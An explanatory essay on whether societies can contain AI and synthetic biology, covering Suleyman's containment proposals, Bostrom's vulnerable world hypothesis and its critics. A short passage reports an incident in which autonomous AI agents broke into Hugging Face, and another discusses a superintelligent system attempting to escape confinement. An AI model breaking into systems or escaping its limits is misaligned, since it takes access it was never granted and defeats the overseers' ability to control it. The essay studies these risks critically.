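# Containing powerful technologies: the social changes proposed and how to judge the result

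## What it means to contain a technology

Containment is a society's ability to monitor, limit, steer and, if necessary, shut down a technology. Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) noted that the word once referred to the American policy of limiting Soviet expansion and is now mostly associated with nuclear power. More recently, it has been used in a debate about technologies that could do harm on a very large scale and that many people may soon be able to obtain, above all advanced AI and synthetic biology (the design of new organisms and the redesign of existing ones).

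Engineers can make powerful technologies safer, but some writers argue that societies will also have to change. The proposed changes affect what people value, how firms earn money, how closely states watch their citizens, how states deal with one another, and how much damage a society can absorb. All of these changes have drawbacks, and some might do more harm than the danger they address. The debate is therefore about both which changes would work and what would count as success.

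"Containment" is the central term of *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman and Bhaskar, 2023), which defines it as the ability to "monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". Mustafa Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI. An excerpt from the book, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023), extends the definition to any stage of development or deployment. It adds that containment sometimes means stopping proliferation, the spread of a technology to more people, firms or states, before it starts.

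### Why technologies spread, and ten steps against it

Suleyman argues that almost every foundational technology in history has become cheaper and easier to use, and then spread. Attempts to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle all failed in the long run, according to the summary of his book in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containment*. Once a technology is released, its makers lose control over what it does. Edison meant the phonograph for recording people's thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted it for music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Suleyman calls this combination of wide diffusion and unpredictable effects "the containment problem".

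Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology make containment harder because they have a great many uses, improve very fast, let a small group do disproportionate damage, and increasingly operate without a person in charge. Rivalry between states, the prospect of profit and a research culture built on open publication drive their development. His most alarming example comes from a seminar on technology risks, where a professor, whom he does not name, pointed out that a benchtop DNA synthesizer costs a few tens of thousands of dollars and claimed that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". Others in the room reasonably objected that such pathogens must be difficult to make, but he treats their doubts mainly as reluctance to face bad news.

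The historical generalization is also weaker than it sounds. People call a technology foundational after it has spread, so a list of foundational technologies leaves out whatever a society abandoned or held back. Suleyman's later chapters are more careful. Another excerpt, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), lists factors that help predict whether a technology is containable: whether it has one use or many, whether it is a physical thing or mostly information, how fast its price is falling, whether it gives a state a large strategic advantage, and whether making it requires scarce materials or skills. Governments could ban CFCs partly because cheaper and safer refrigerants existed. On this account, spread is a strong tendency with identifiable causes, some of which a society can act on.

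The book closes with ten steps for doing so, which sort roughly into four kinds.

- **Technical:** a publicly backed program of safety research on the scale of Apollo, and audits to check that safety measures work.
- **Economic:** the use of chokepoints (scarce inputs such as advanced chips) to slow development and buy time, and forms of company that tie profit to a public purpose.
- **Political:** governments that build technology as well as regulate it, and treaties between them.
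- **Cultural:** critics who become practitioners, engineers who share their failures openly, and popular movements that press for containment.

The tenth step is coherence, meaning that the other nine should reinforce one another. Very little of the work in these ten steps is engineering, and even an audit requires someone with the right to demand it.

Reviewers with different concerns think the program underestimates the political difficulties. In *AI's Wave* (2024), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of the proposals naive. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty, and argue that an international AI safety program is more like the second, a "wicked problem" that money alone would not solve. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), in a review also titled *The Coming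 Wave*, object to Suleyman's reliance on the nation-state. They argue that if nearly anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no state can contain them alone, and states will have to give up some sovereignty to cooperate. Suleyman partly concedes the point, writing that the "we" who are supposed to fix technology's problems does not yet exist and has to be built.

### Five senses of the word

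Suleyman's definition covers at least five achievements. A society might prevent a technology from being developed, delay it, restrict who has access to it, restrict what people do with it, or keep the ability to shut it down later. In practice, a society can readily achieve one of these without the others. The table shows how each applies to nuclear weapons, cars, and openly downloadable AI models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) so that anyone can copy and run them.

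| Sense | Nuclear weapons | Cars | Openly downloadable AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No development | Failed by 1945 | Never a serious aim | Failed |
| Delay | Partly achieved: weapons-grade material is slow and costly to make | Slight: Britain required someone to walk ahead of self-propelled vehicles until 1896 | Possible only before release |
| Restricted access | Largely achieved: a handful of states have them | Weak: most adults can qualify for a license | Lost at release |
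| Restricted use | No use in war since 1945, though no authority could enforce this | Strong but imperfect: speed limits, crash standards, insurance | The law can punish harmful uses, but nobody can watch every private copy |
| Ability to shut down | Owners can dismantle their own arsenals; nobody can make them | Easy for one car or one faulty design, close to impossible for cars in general | Possible for copies on commercial servers, not for private ones |

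Governments contain nuclear weapons mainly by restricting who can get them, and cars mainly by regulating how people use them. The answers to Suleyman's questions explain much of the difference. A nuclear bomb has one purpose and needs material that few can produce. A car is useful to nearly everyone, but it is large, carries a number plate and runs on public roads, so the police can see how people drive it. An AI model file is as widely useful as a car, but the police can see almost nothing of how people use it.

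The last row fails for a different reason in each column. A nuclear state's weapons prevent others from forcing it to disarm. A government that tried to withdraw the car would do enormous harm, because daily life has grown around it. A downloaded model has too many copies to withdraw. The car example is a problem for anyone who hopes to deploy a technology first and keep an off switch in reserve, because the switch can still work when using it would do too much harm. Suleyman observes that the more powerful a technology is, the more deeply it works its way into social life.

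Before releasing an open model, a developer can wait, test it or decide not to publish it. After release, most options are gone. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Suleyman said he was worried about the open release of future generations of models, not the models available then. Publishing one model does not publish its successors, and the largest models need expensive hardware to run, so access to the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) can still be restricted even after control over a particular model is permanently lost.

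People who want AI contained may want different laws. In 2023, according to Axios, Suleyman proposed that governments license powerful systems, which would restrict access. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models, which would delay them.

### Does the argument change its subject?

Andrew Gregory, a technology journalist, argues in *The Coming Wave book review* that the ambiguity damages the book. He says Suleyman first uses "containment" to mean the complete removal of a technology, which never works, and ends up using it to mean something close to regulation, which Suleyman recommends as the solution. Gregory says containment in the second sense has succeeded many times. His examples are guns, cars, chemical weapons, electrical installations and crossbows, which he says cause fewer calamities than they would without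 rules.

This is a slightly harsh reading of the text. Suleyman's first chapter already defines containment as "controlling, curbing, or even stopping" the new technologies, and a later one compares it to guardrails rather than a magic box with the technology sealed inside. But there is a problem with his inference that containment is "not possible" because technologies have a long record of spreading. That record bears on whether societies can prevent development or restrict access. It provides very little evidence about whether they can govern use after a technology has spread, and the example of the car suggests that they often can.

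Suleyman's worry still partly holds, since Gregory himself describes regulation as imperfect and frustratingly slow, though often effective in the end. Slow regulation was tolerable with cars because each crash did limited damage and regulators could learn from thousands of them, though more than a million people a year still die in traffic. With an engineered pathogen that could kill millions, regulators would have no such series of small accidents to learn from, and a rule that nearly everyone obeyed would not be enough. Suleyman also says that regulation does not stop accidents or determined bad actors. Restricting how people use such a technology is therefore too weak, and a society has to restrict access to it or prevent its development, which societies have a poor record of doing.

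So the disagreement is a factual one, about whether any coming technology really has this pattern of damage. Gregory finds nothing in the book to convince him that AI is more dangerous than many earlier inventions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated the opposite view in general terms. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

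### One system, or the technology as a whole

AI developers also use "containment" in a narrower sense, to mean confining a single system by running it in a sealed environment, limiting the tools it can use and keeping the means to switch it off. Suleyman used the word this way in a post on X on 7 January 2026, in which he contrasted containment with alignment, the work of giving an AI system the right aims. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* describes containment as setting boundaries on a system, restricting its agency and enforcing the limits, and alignment as getting it to reflect human values and act in humanity's interest. The News International's *Microsoft AI chief questions how safe current AI really is* distinguishes hard constraints on what a system can do from the design of its objectives. Suleyman objected to the order of the work,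 writing that alignment without enforceable limits amounts to "asking nicely".

Confinement, alignment and containment in society can each succeed while the others fail. A company may confine every system it runs while a competitor publishes the weights of a comparable model. Aligning one model does not stop someone else from training a badly aligned one. A state may license a few trusted developers, and one of them may still lose control of a system. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model.

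In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its autonomous agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software. Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* reports Suleyman's view that controlling such systems will be a very big challenge. The break-in was one company's failure to confine particular systems. Whether society had contained the technology depends on other facts, such as whether any outside authority could have ordered a halt and whether other developers were running similar agents under similar safeguards.

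Suleyman's order of priority is open to question. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer. If no confinement could hold such a system against a determined attempt to escape, safety would depend on the system not making the attempt, which is a matter of alignment. In his favor, developers who discover bad aims can only do something about them if they can still stop the system. Containment and alignment therefore depend on each other, so the slogan about steering and control is slightly oversimplified.

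The same essay shows how the engineering problem becomes a social one. Suleyman argues that a system that keeps improving must be contained and aligned continuously, that every laboratory, start-up and government has to take part, and that bad actors are a further problem. His own company favors AI specialized for fields such as medical diagnosis, which fits his rule that technologies with fewer uses are easier to contain. But other companies don't have to make the same choice, and he acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may move faster.

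### Three ways to fail

The obvious failure is catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, a war fought with automated weapons or an AI system that nobody can stop. Suleyman's book describes two others. One is oppressive control, in which a state or group of states watches everyone all the time to prevent catastrophe. The other is stagnation, in which bans and moratoriums leave a society unable to solve its problems. Suleyman and Bhaskar use "the dilemma" to mean the growing likelihood that both new technologies and their absence could lead to disaster. "The narrow path" is their name for a balance between openness and closure that avoids both catastrophe and dystopia. Avoiding all three failures may not be enough to count as success, since a society could do so and still be a poor place to live.

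The path is narrow because the usual protection against one failure is a step toward another. For example, if one in a million owners of a DNA synthesizer might misuse it, and a single misuse would be intolerable, a state that wants to be certain has to watch every owner. As the machine gets cheaper, the state has to watch more people. It could ban the machine instead, but then medical researchers would lose it too. Suleyman thinks this is why the chances of staying on the path shrink over time, as prices fall and capabilities rise.

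Stagnation can in turn lead to catastrophe. Suleyman claims that technologically stagnant societies are historically unstable and prone to collapse. That claim is sweeping, and ancient Egypt, which lasted some three thousand years with slow technical change, is evidence against it. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a society which stops developing vaccines or clean energy stays exposed to the next pandemic and to a warming climate. Oppressive control, such as policing what scientists may publish, will slow useful research along with the dangerous kind, and the surveillance system a government builds to enforce it is itself a powerful technology that somebody has to contain.

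Each sense of containment carries a different mixture of these risks. Preventing development tends toward stagnation, as does delaying it indefinitely. Restricting access concentrates power in whoever keeps it. Restricting use requires monitoring users. Being able to shut a technology down requires an authority strong enough to do it, and that authority may use its power for other purposes. In a passage that the P2P Foundation reproduces, Suleyman accepts that limiting proliferation means "real censorship, possibly well beyond national borders", and admits that he is not always sure where the right balance lies.

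## Why a dangerous technology might require a different kind of society

Suleyman wrote his ten steps with AI and synthetic biology in mind. Nick Bostrom's earlier argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) does not depend on what any one technology can do. He starts from the possibility of an invention that a world organized like ours could not survive, and asks which changes would give general protection.

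### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls, mostly white, and is far richer and longer-lived as a result. It has not yet drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

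In the simplest version of the urn, each draw has the same small chance q of being black, whatever came before. The chance of at least one black ball in n draws is then 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were one in a thousand, this chance would pass one half after about 700 draws and keep rising toward certainty with further draws. Bostrom gives no value for q, and some of his critics deny that invention works like this.

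Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933, on a walk he took after reading, to his annoyance, that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and partly for that reason only nine states have them.

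In this version of history, Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them the secret. A government could ban physics research, but some of the expelled students would guess why, and foreign scientists would make the discovery too. The police could confiscate glass and batteries but would never find them all. Extortionists, fanatics and people who just want to see what happens would destroy many cities. The survivors would live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, and anyone caught with forbidden materials would be executed on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

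In the thought experiment, Bostrom keeps people and institutions as they were in 1933 and changes one fact of physics, which nobody controlled.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

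- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital national security interests are at stake.
- A large population of people and states has a wide, recognizably human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

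Bostrom defines "devastation" as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. Fifteen per cent of the population is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because even people who are very suspicious of surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent something on this scale.

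"Technology" here covers scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as well as machines.

Even if the hypothesis is true, civilization is not necessarily doomed. A vulnerability can close, for instance when someone invents an affordable defense. Society can also change the semi-anarchic condition enough that the dangerous technology does not lead to catastrophe, which is called stabilization.

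### Four kinds of vulnerability

**Type 1** is the "easy nukes" case, in which destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will cause it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, and a few hundred of them could devastate civilization by each destroying one city, without any coordination. The harder a weapon is to make, the more damage each use must do for the world to be vulnerable. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to end within a few years.

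**Type 2a** involves a few powerful actors, usually states, that can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both superpowers could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because they kept missiles on submarines that an enemy could not find. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches nearly impossible to detect, the side that struck first would have survived, or at least believed it would. Even a government that wanted peace would then have had a reason to attack before its rival did. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could have a similar structure, in which the leading developer must choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

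In **Type 2b**, a great many people each do slight damage, and the damage adds up. It requires no powerful actors. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is so sensitive to carbon dioxide that ordinary driving, farming and manufacturing raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.

**Type 0** is an accident. In the "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment unexpectedly starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the Earth. The decision-makers mean no harm and are not racing anyone. They go ahead because they wrongly judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. Physicists consider this accident almost impossible, but calculations can contain mistakes. The American Castle Bravo bomb test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb contributed to the explosion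 when scientists had assumed it would not.

Only type 1 depends on people with very unusual motives. In types 2a and 2b, ordinary people and governments do the damage for ordinary reasons, so a society that could catch every terrorist would still be exposed to both.

### The argument by elimination

Bostrom gets from the hypothesis to his conclusion by ruling out alternatives.

1. If technological development continues and the semi-anarchic condition persists, devastation will at some point become extremely likely.
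2. Stabilization could come from restricting technological development, from narrowing the range of human motives, from extremely effective preventive policing, or from effective global governance.
3. Restricting technology does not give general protection.
4. Changing motives does not give it either.
5. General protection therefore requires policing and global governance.

The second premise is less arbitrary than it looks, because each response removes one of the hypothesis's four conditions: continued development and the three features of the semi-anarchic state. If the hypothesis is true, avoiding devastation requires changing at least one of them. This framing leaves no separate place for defenses such as better vaccines, because if they always arrived in time, the first premise would be false. Bostrom discusses them under differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous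 technologies relative to protective ones. He thinks this can gain time but is not a solution where destruction stays easier than defense.

**Giving up technology.** Because Bostrom counts ideas and methods as technology, giving it up in general would mean ending almost all invention. He thinks this is unrealistic and would be a disaster if it succeeded, because permanent stagnation would prevent humanity from reaching most of its potential. He is much more open to restricting particular technologies. For example, he opposes work on bioweapons and on laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power could make up for that risk.

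The argument depends partly on the broad definition. Many options lie between ending all invention and avoiding one enrichment method, such as closing a whole field of virology. Showing that the extreme option is hopeless does not rule these out. In Bostrom's defense, a society that closed one dangerous field could still make dangerous discoveries in others, so its protection would be partial.

**Changing motives.** With some type 1 technologies, one remaining person willing to use them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. With type 2b, a modest private gain would tempt most ordinary people to contribute to the harm. Bostrom sees more promise in changing motives for type 2a, where a change of attitude in a few governments could matter a great deal, but he considers this difficult and at best a supplement to other measures.

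He also considers several more familiar precautions. Secrecy fails when someone else makes the discovery, and controls on materials fail when the materials are already widely available, like the glass and metal in the thought experiment. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying, and one developer's caution achieves little if less cautious developers follow.

That leaves policing and governance. The table shows which social changes would address each type. Bostrom says little about type 0, so most of that column is inferred from his definition.

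| Change | Type 1: easy nukes | Type 2a: safe first strike | Type 2b: worse global warming | Type 0: surprising strangelets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up particular technologies | Buys time | Buys time, if rivals do the same | Buys time, if a substitute exists | Works only if someone suspects the danger |
| Changing motives | Weak, since one attacker may be enough | Useful, since only a few states matter | Weak, since the gains tempt nearly everyone | Good intentions do not help, though caution might |
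| Preventive policing | Main remedy | Doubtful, and may make rivalry worse | Helps to enforce rules, but often isn't essential | Little |
| Global governance | Needed if some states refuse to police | Main remedy | Main remedy | Could make everyone wait, if someone suspects the danger |

Some cases need both policing and governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom concludes that policing and governance together would stabilize "most vulnerabilities". Type 0 is the obvious exception, because even a perfectly coordinated world could make a mistake.

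The conclusion depends largely on the word "general". Each rejected measure fails against some possible technologies but may work well against others. Someone worried mainly about engineered pandemics could accept every premise and still prefer a narrower policy. Bostrom himself suggests that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers wouldn't need their own machines. The case for his larger changes is strongest for people who want protection against dangers nobody has identified yet.

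Bostrom also argues that society should not wait until a danger appears, because the warning may come too late. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain the next day how anyone could use it to kill millions, leaving hours or days to respond. International agreements take years or decades. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, but they achieved only limited disarmament. Bostrom acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, is a more encouraging case. He suggests that states could build the capacity for intensive policing in advance and leave most of it unused, though he admits that building it would make oppression more likely.

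### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

Bostrom also doesn't claim that stronger policing and global governance would be desirable on balance. They could protect despots from rebellion, force everyone to conform, and expose the whole world to harm if a bad ideology captured its government. He mentions these dangers without trying to weigh them. His argument is *pro tanto*, meaning it gives a reason in favor that other reasons may outweigh. Critics have sometimes missed this. In the discussion of *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author concedes the point but still thinks Bostrom's narrower claim is wrong.

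According to Bostrom, the strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but this leaves out timing. The hypothesis is only that the dangerous capabilities will arrive "at some point", and a vulnerability five hundred years away would be a poor reason to build a surveillance system now. The strength of the reason also depends on whether the new institutions would still be working, and run by decent people, when the danger arrived.

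### The friendly world

The physicist Michael Nielsen describes an opposing position, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). In one possible formulation, humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if it stays in the semi-anarchic condition. Nielsen places this at one end of a continuum, and it is not the strict negation of Bostrom's view. For example, a technology that was bound to kill a fifth of humanity but left civilization standing would fit Bostrom's hypothesis without refuting Nielsen's.

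The record so far supports the friendly view, since humanity has made a huge number of inventions and none has devastated it. Only survivors can look at this record, which is a good reason to discount it as evidence about the risk of extinction. That reason is much weaker for Bostrom's lower threshold, because a civilization that had lost 15 per cent of its people would still be there to remember it. The record is therefore evidence that black balls were rare among past inventions. It is weaker evidence about future ones, because new knowledge makes possible kinds of invention that nobody has tried before.

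Some people make the stronger argument that if simple recipes for catastrophe existed, nature would have hit on one by chance. Nielsen considers Ice-9, a fictional ice that freezes any water it touches. If it were easy to form, the argument goes, the oceans would have frozen long ago. He replies that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random mixing has produced only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understands water can search for the dangerous arrangement directly, which is how new weapons are generally found.

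Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers it. Yet magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen out of carbon dioxide, so someone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry, and then the fire would be trivial to start. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that a world can seem safe because its inhabitants are ignorant, but it doesn't show whether Earth has a similar danger.

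He thinks the past hundred years of science should make people seriously consider that the friendly view is wrong. Nuclear weapons are his best example, though they also support the friendly view. He estimates that the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy costs are not what keeps these weapons rare. They are rare because the fissile material is very hard to make. Nobody arranged for it to be hard, but eighty years of further physics have not produced an easy bomb.

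Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern all the technologies that anyone might ever develop. Nielsen observes that people fall back on intuitions from their own training, so a physicist, who has seen simple rules produce shocking results, tends to take the danger more seriously than an economist does. In support of the friendly hypothesis, Nielsen also points out that how destructive something is depends on its surroundings. A fire does less damage in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a virus does less damage in a population with immunity. If so, people can partly make their world friendlier. Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept universal surveillance and suspects that there are alternatives.

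### Are small groups becoming more dangerous?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper in November 2018 in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He noted that many people believe guns, bombs, germs and computer hacking are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but said he had yet to see a data series that showed it. He later added a 2012 claim by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also added a remark by Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had plotted a standard index of the lethality of weapons. The index rose extremely steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

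This is good evidence against the claim that ordinary technical progress has steadily given individuals more destructive power. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's hypothesis, which allows for a sudden jump. Nobody could have predicted fission from a chart of the power of bombs up to 1938. Cost per death is also an imperfect measure. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, someone who downloads an AI model does not pay for its training, and a contagious pathogen can spread at no further cost to whoever released it. Without a trend, though, the claim that such a jump is near needs evidence about particular technologies, which Bostrom's general argument does not provide.

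Hanson also objects to Bostrom's method. Lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law, and he worries that the same holds for policy about the future. Too little governance could lead to an unlikely catastrophe, but so could too much, such as a permanent world tyranny, and it is very hard to say which should weigh more. Bostrom listed the familiar disadvantages of governance and looked for new advantages, while Hanson thinks an honest inquiry would look for new disadvantages too. Bostrom could fairly answer that he never claimed to have done the weighing, and that ignoring extreme cases also has consequences. He recommends starting with modest measures, such as tracking key biological materials and background checks for staff in certain laboratories. Hanson thinks the priority should be finding better ways of governing that bring the benefits without the disadvantages.

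The two disagree more sharply about waiting. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said of AI that he expected to see concrete signs of trouble before it was too late, and that money spent early could do more good elsewhere. This is plausible for a technology that improves step by step and fails in small ways first, but much less so for a recipe that someone can publish in an afternoon. The Cold War is also a difficult case for his view, since the warnings were very clear and most of the weapons still remained in place for decades.

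### Whether invention is a blind draw

The astronomer Milan Ćirković objects to the simple urn's assumption that nobody knows the color of a ball before pulling it out. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes that researchers look into the urn, find the black balls and leave them there. He wants a map of possible technologies, similar to the "tech tree" in strategy games, showing which inventions depend on which others and where the dangers lie. He thinks such a map must be possible in principle because engineers develop technologies through many explicit steps that build on earlier ones. He answers the charge that general relinquishment is hopeless by comparing it to car repair, which mechanics do every day even though it looks hopeless to someone who doesn't know what the parts do.

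One objection is that the space of possible inventions is far too large to map. Ćirković answers with a list of pessimists who were proved wrong, including Auguste Comte, who said nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. The list proves little, since one could also list confident promises that failed, and Ćirković concedes that it doesn't show the problem is solvable. The car comparison is weak too, because a mechanic works on a machine that other people have already designed and repaired many times, while the map would have to include machines that nobody has built.

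Bostrom anticipated some of this in the same paper, where he revises the urn so that a ball's texture gives clues to its color, some balls are tied together with elastic, and many people reach in at once. The crowd is the main difficulty for Ćirković, because even a perfect map would only show people which balls to leave alone, and one person who ignored it could undo everyone else's restraint. Enforcing that restraint worldwide would require much the same policing and global governance that Ćirković hopes to avoid. The map might also help people who want to cause harm. Szilard could not warn his colleagues without spreading the idea, and a detailed guide to civilization-ending inventions would raise the same problem on a larger scale.

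Mapping could still be very useful for technologies that need rare skills or large facilities. If only a few laboratories could take the next step, warning them might be enough, and governments could use a reliable map to choose which fields to watch instead of watching everybody. This would weaken the case for general surveillance, but it would not address the easy nukes scenario, in which every student is a potential inventor.

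Ćirković adds that the list of responses is incomplete. Settling space would let people test risky technologies far from everyone else, although he accepts that this won't happen soon. He also argues that the apocalyptic residual can grow or shrink. Totalitarian rule can turn people against humanity, so heavy surveillance might produce more of the people it is supposed to stop. His only detailed example of this is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. He thinks persuading some of these people to give up their beliefs would at least gain time, and might be enough to prevent attacks that need several people.

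## Changing values, norms and public demands

Bostrom doesn't think changing people's motives would give general protection against dangerous technology, but he allows that it might help where only a few people or governments matter. Other philosophers are much more hopeful about it. Less ambitious approaches include norms, which can make a technology so shameful that leaders won't use it, and organized protest, which can force governments and firms to give way whatever they privately want.

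### Making people more moral

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu made the most ambitious proposal in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. *Moral Enhancement*, an article drawn from the book, argues that human moral psychology evolved to suit groups of no more than about 150 people, the size in which people lived for most of human history. People care about family and friends, mistrust strangers and discount the distant future. Causing harm feels worse to them than failing to help, and they feel less responsible for harm they cause as part of a crowd.

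Rights against being harmed were enough to protect people in small groups. But harming has always been easier than helping, and technology has now given people the power to end all higher life on Earth. Persson and Savulescu call an event that would make worthwhile life permanently impossible "Ultimate Harm".

Persson and Savulescu's main example is climate change. Billions of people each add an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide to the air, and the damage will fall mostly on people who are poorer or not yet born. Cutting back makes sense for one person only if enough others will too, and trust weakens as the group grows. Laws could make everyone cut back, but Persson and Savulescu doubt that a politician who proposed tough ones would be re-elected.

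Persson and Savulescu therefore want to supplement moral education with drugs, genetic selection or engineering, and devices that act on the brain. In *The duty to be morally enhanced* (2017), they say the aim is to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and that people have a duty to develop safe and cost-effective ways of doing so. They don't claim that such methods exist. The research is at an early stage, and they accept that it may not produce them in time, or at all.

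They also discuss a bootstrapping problem, since the people who develop and choose the enhancements will need them themselves. They reply that the situation is desperate enough to justify researching them anyway. This is a fair defense of the research, but it doesn't settle who would take the drug. If it were voluntary, it would appeal mostly to people who already worry about being good. Making it compulsory would require giving some government the power to alter its citizens' minds, which would be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

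Another objection is that democracy can handle these threats without any enhancement. Its defenders sometimes cite the jury theorem, which says that if voters decide independently and each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. With 10,001 voters who are each right 51 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Persson and Savulescu point out that if bias lowers each voter's accuracy to 49 per cent, the majority is wrong about 98 per cent of the time. The outcome therefore depends on whether the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which they infer from evolutionary psychology without measuring it.

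### Halving the number of attackers

Bostrom considers the same idea under the name "preference modification" and asks how much it would reduce the risk. Suppose a new technology would devastate civilization if at least N people used it maliciously, and nobody knows N. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely, so that N is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10,000 and 100,000. If the possible values cover five orders of magnitude, and A people are willing to attack, the chance that A is enough is

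P = log₁₀(A) / 5

Halving A lowers P by log₁₀(2)/5, or about 6 percentage points, whatever A's starting point in the range. With 8,000 willing attackers, P falls from 78 to 72 per cent. Halving P would require reducing the 8,000 attackers to about 90. Bostrom puts the benefit of halving the group at 5 or 10 per cent. The 5 per cent figure corresponds to a range of six orders of magnitude, and the 10 per cent figure to a range of three.

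The calculation assumes that attackers act alone. If a weapon took five people working together, and they met at random, halving the share of willing people would leave one thirty-second as many willing teams, and the risk would fall by about 30 points. The actual reduction would be smaller because extremists look for one another, but changing motives clearly reduces the risk from plots more than the risk from lone attackers.

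Screening people who would have access to a dangerous technology is more useful while the technology is new. If only trained staff in a certain kind of laboratory can use it at first, screening applicants could noticeably reduce the risk during those first few years. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess the suitability of staff who will have access to them. Bostrom notes two gaps in the present system: a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules, and the checks mostly cover access to samples, although access to information is increasingly the greater worry.

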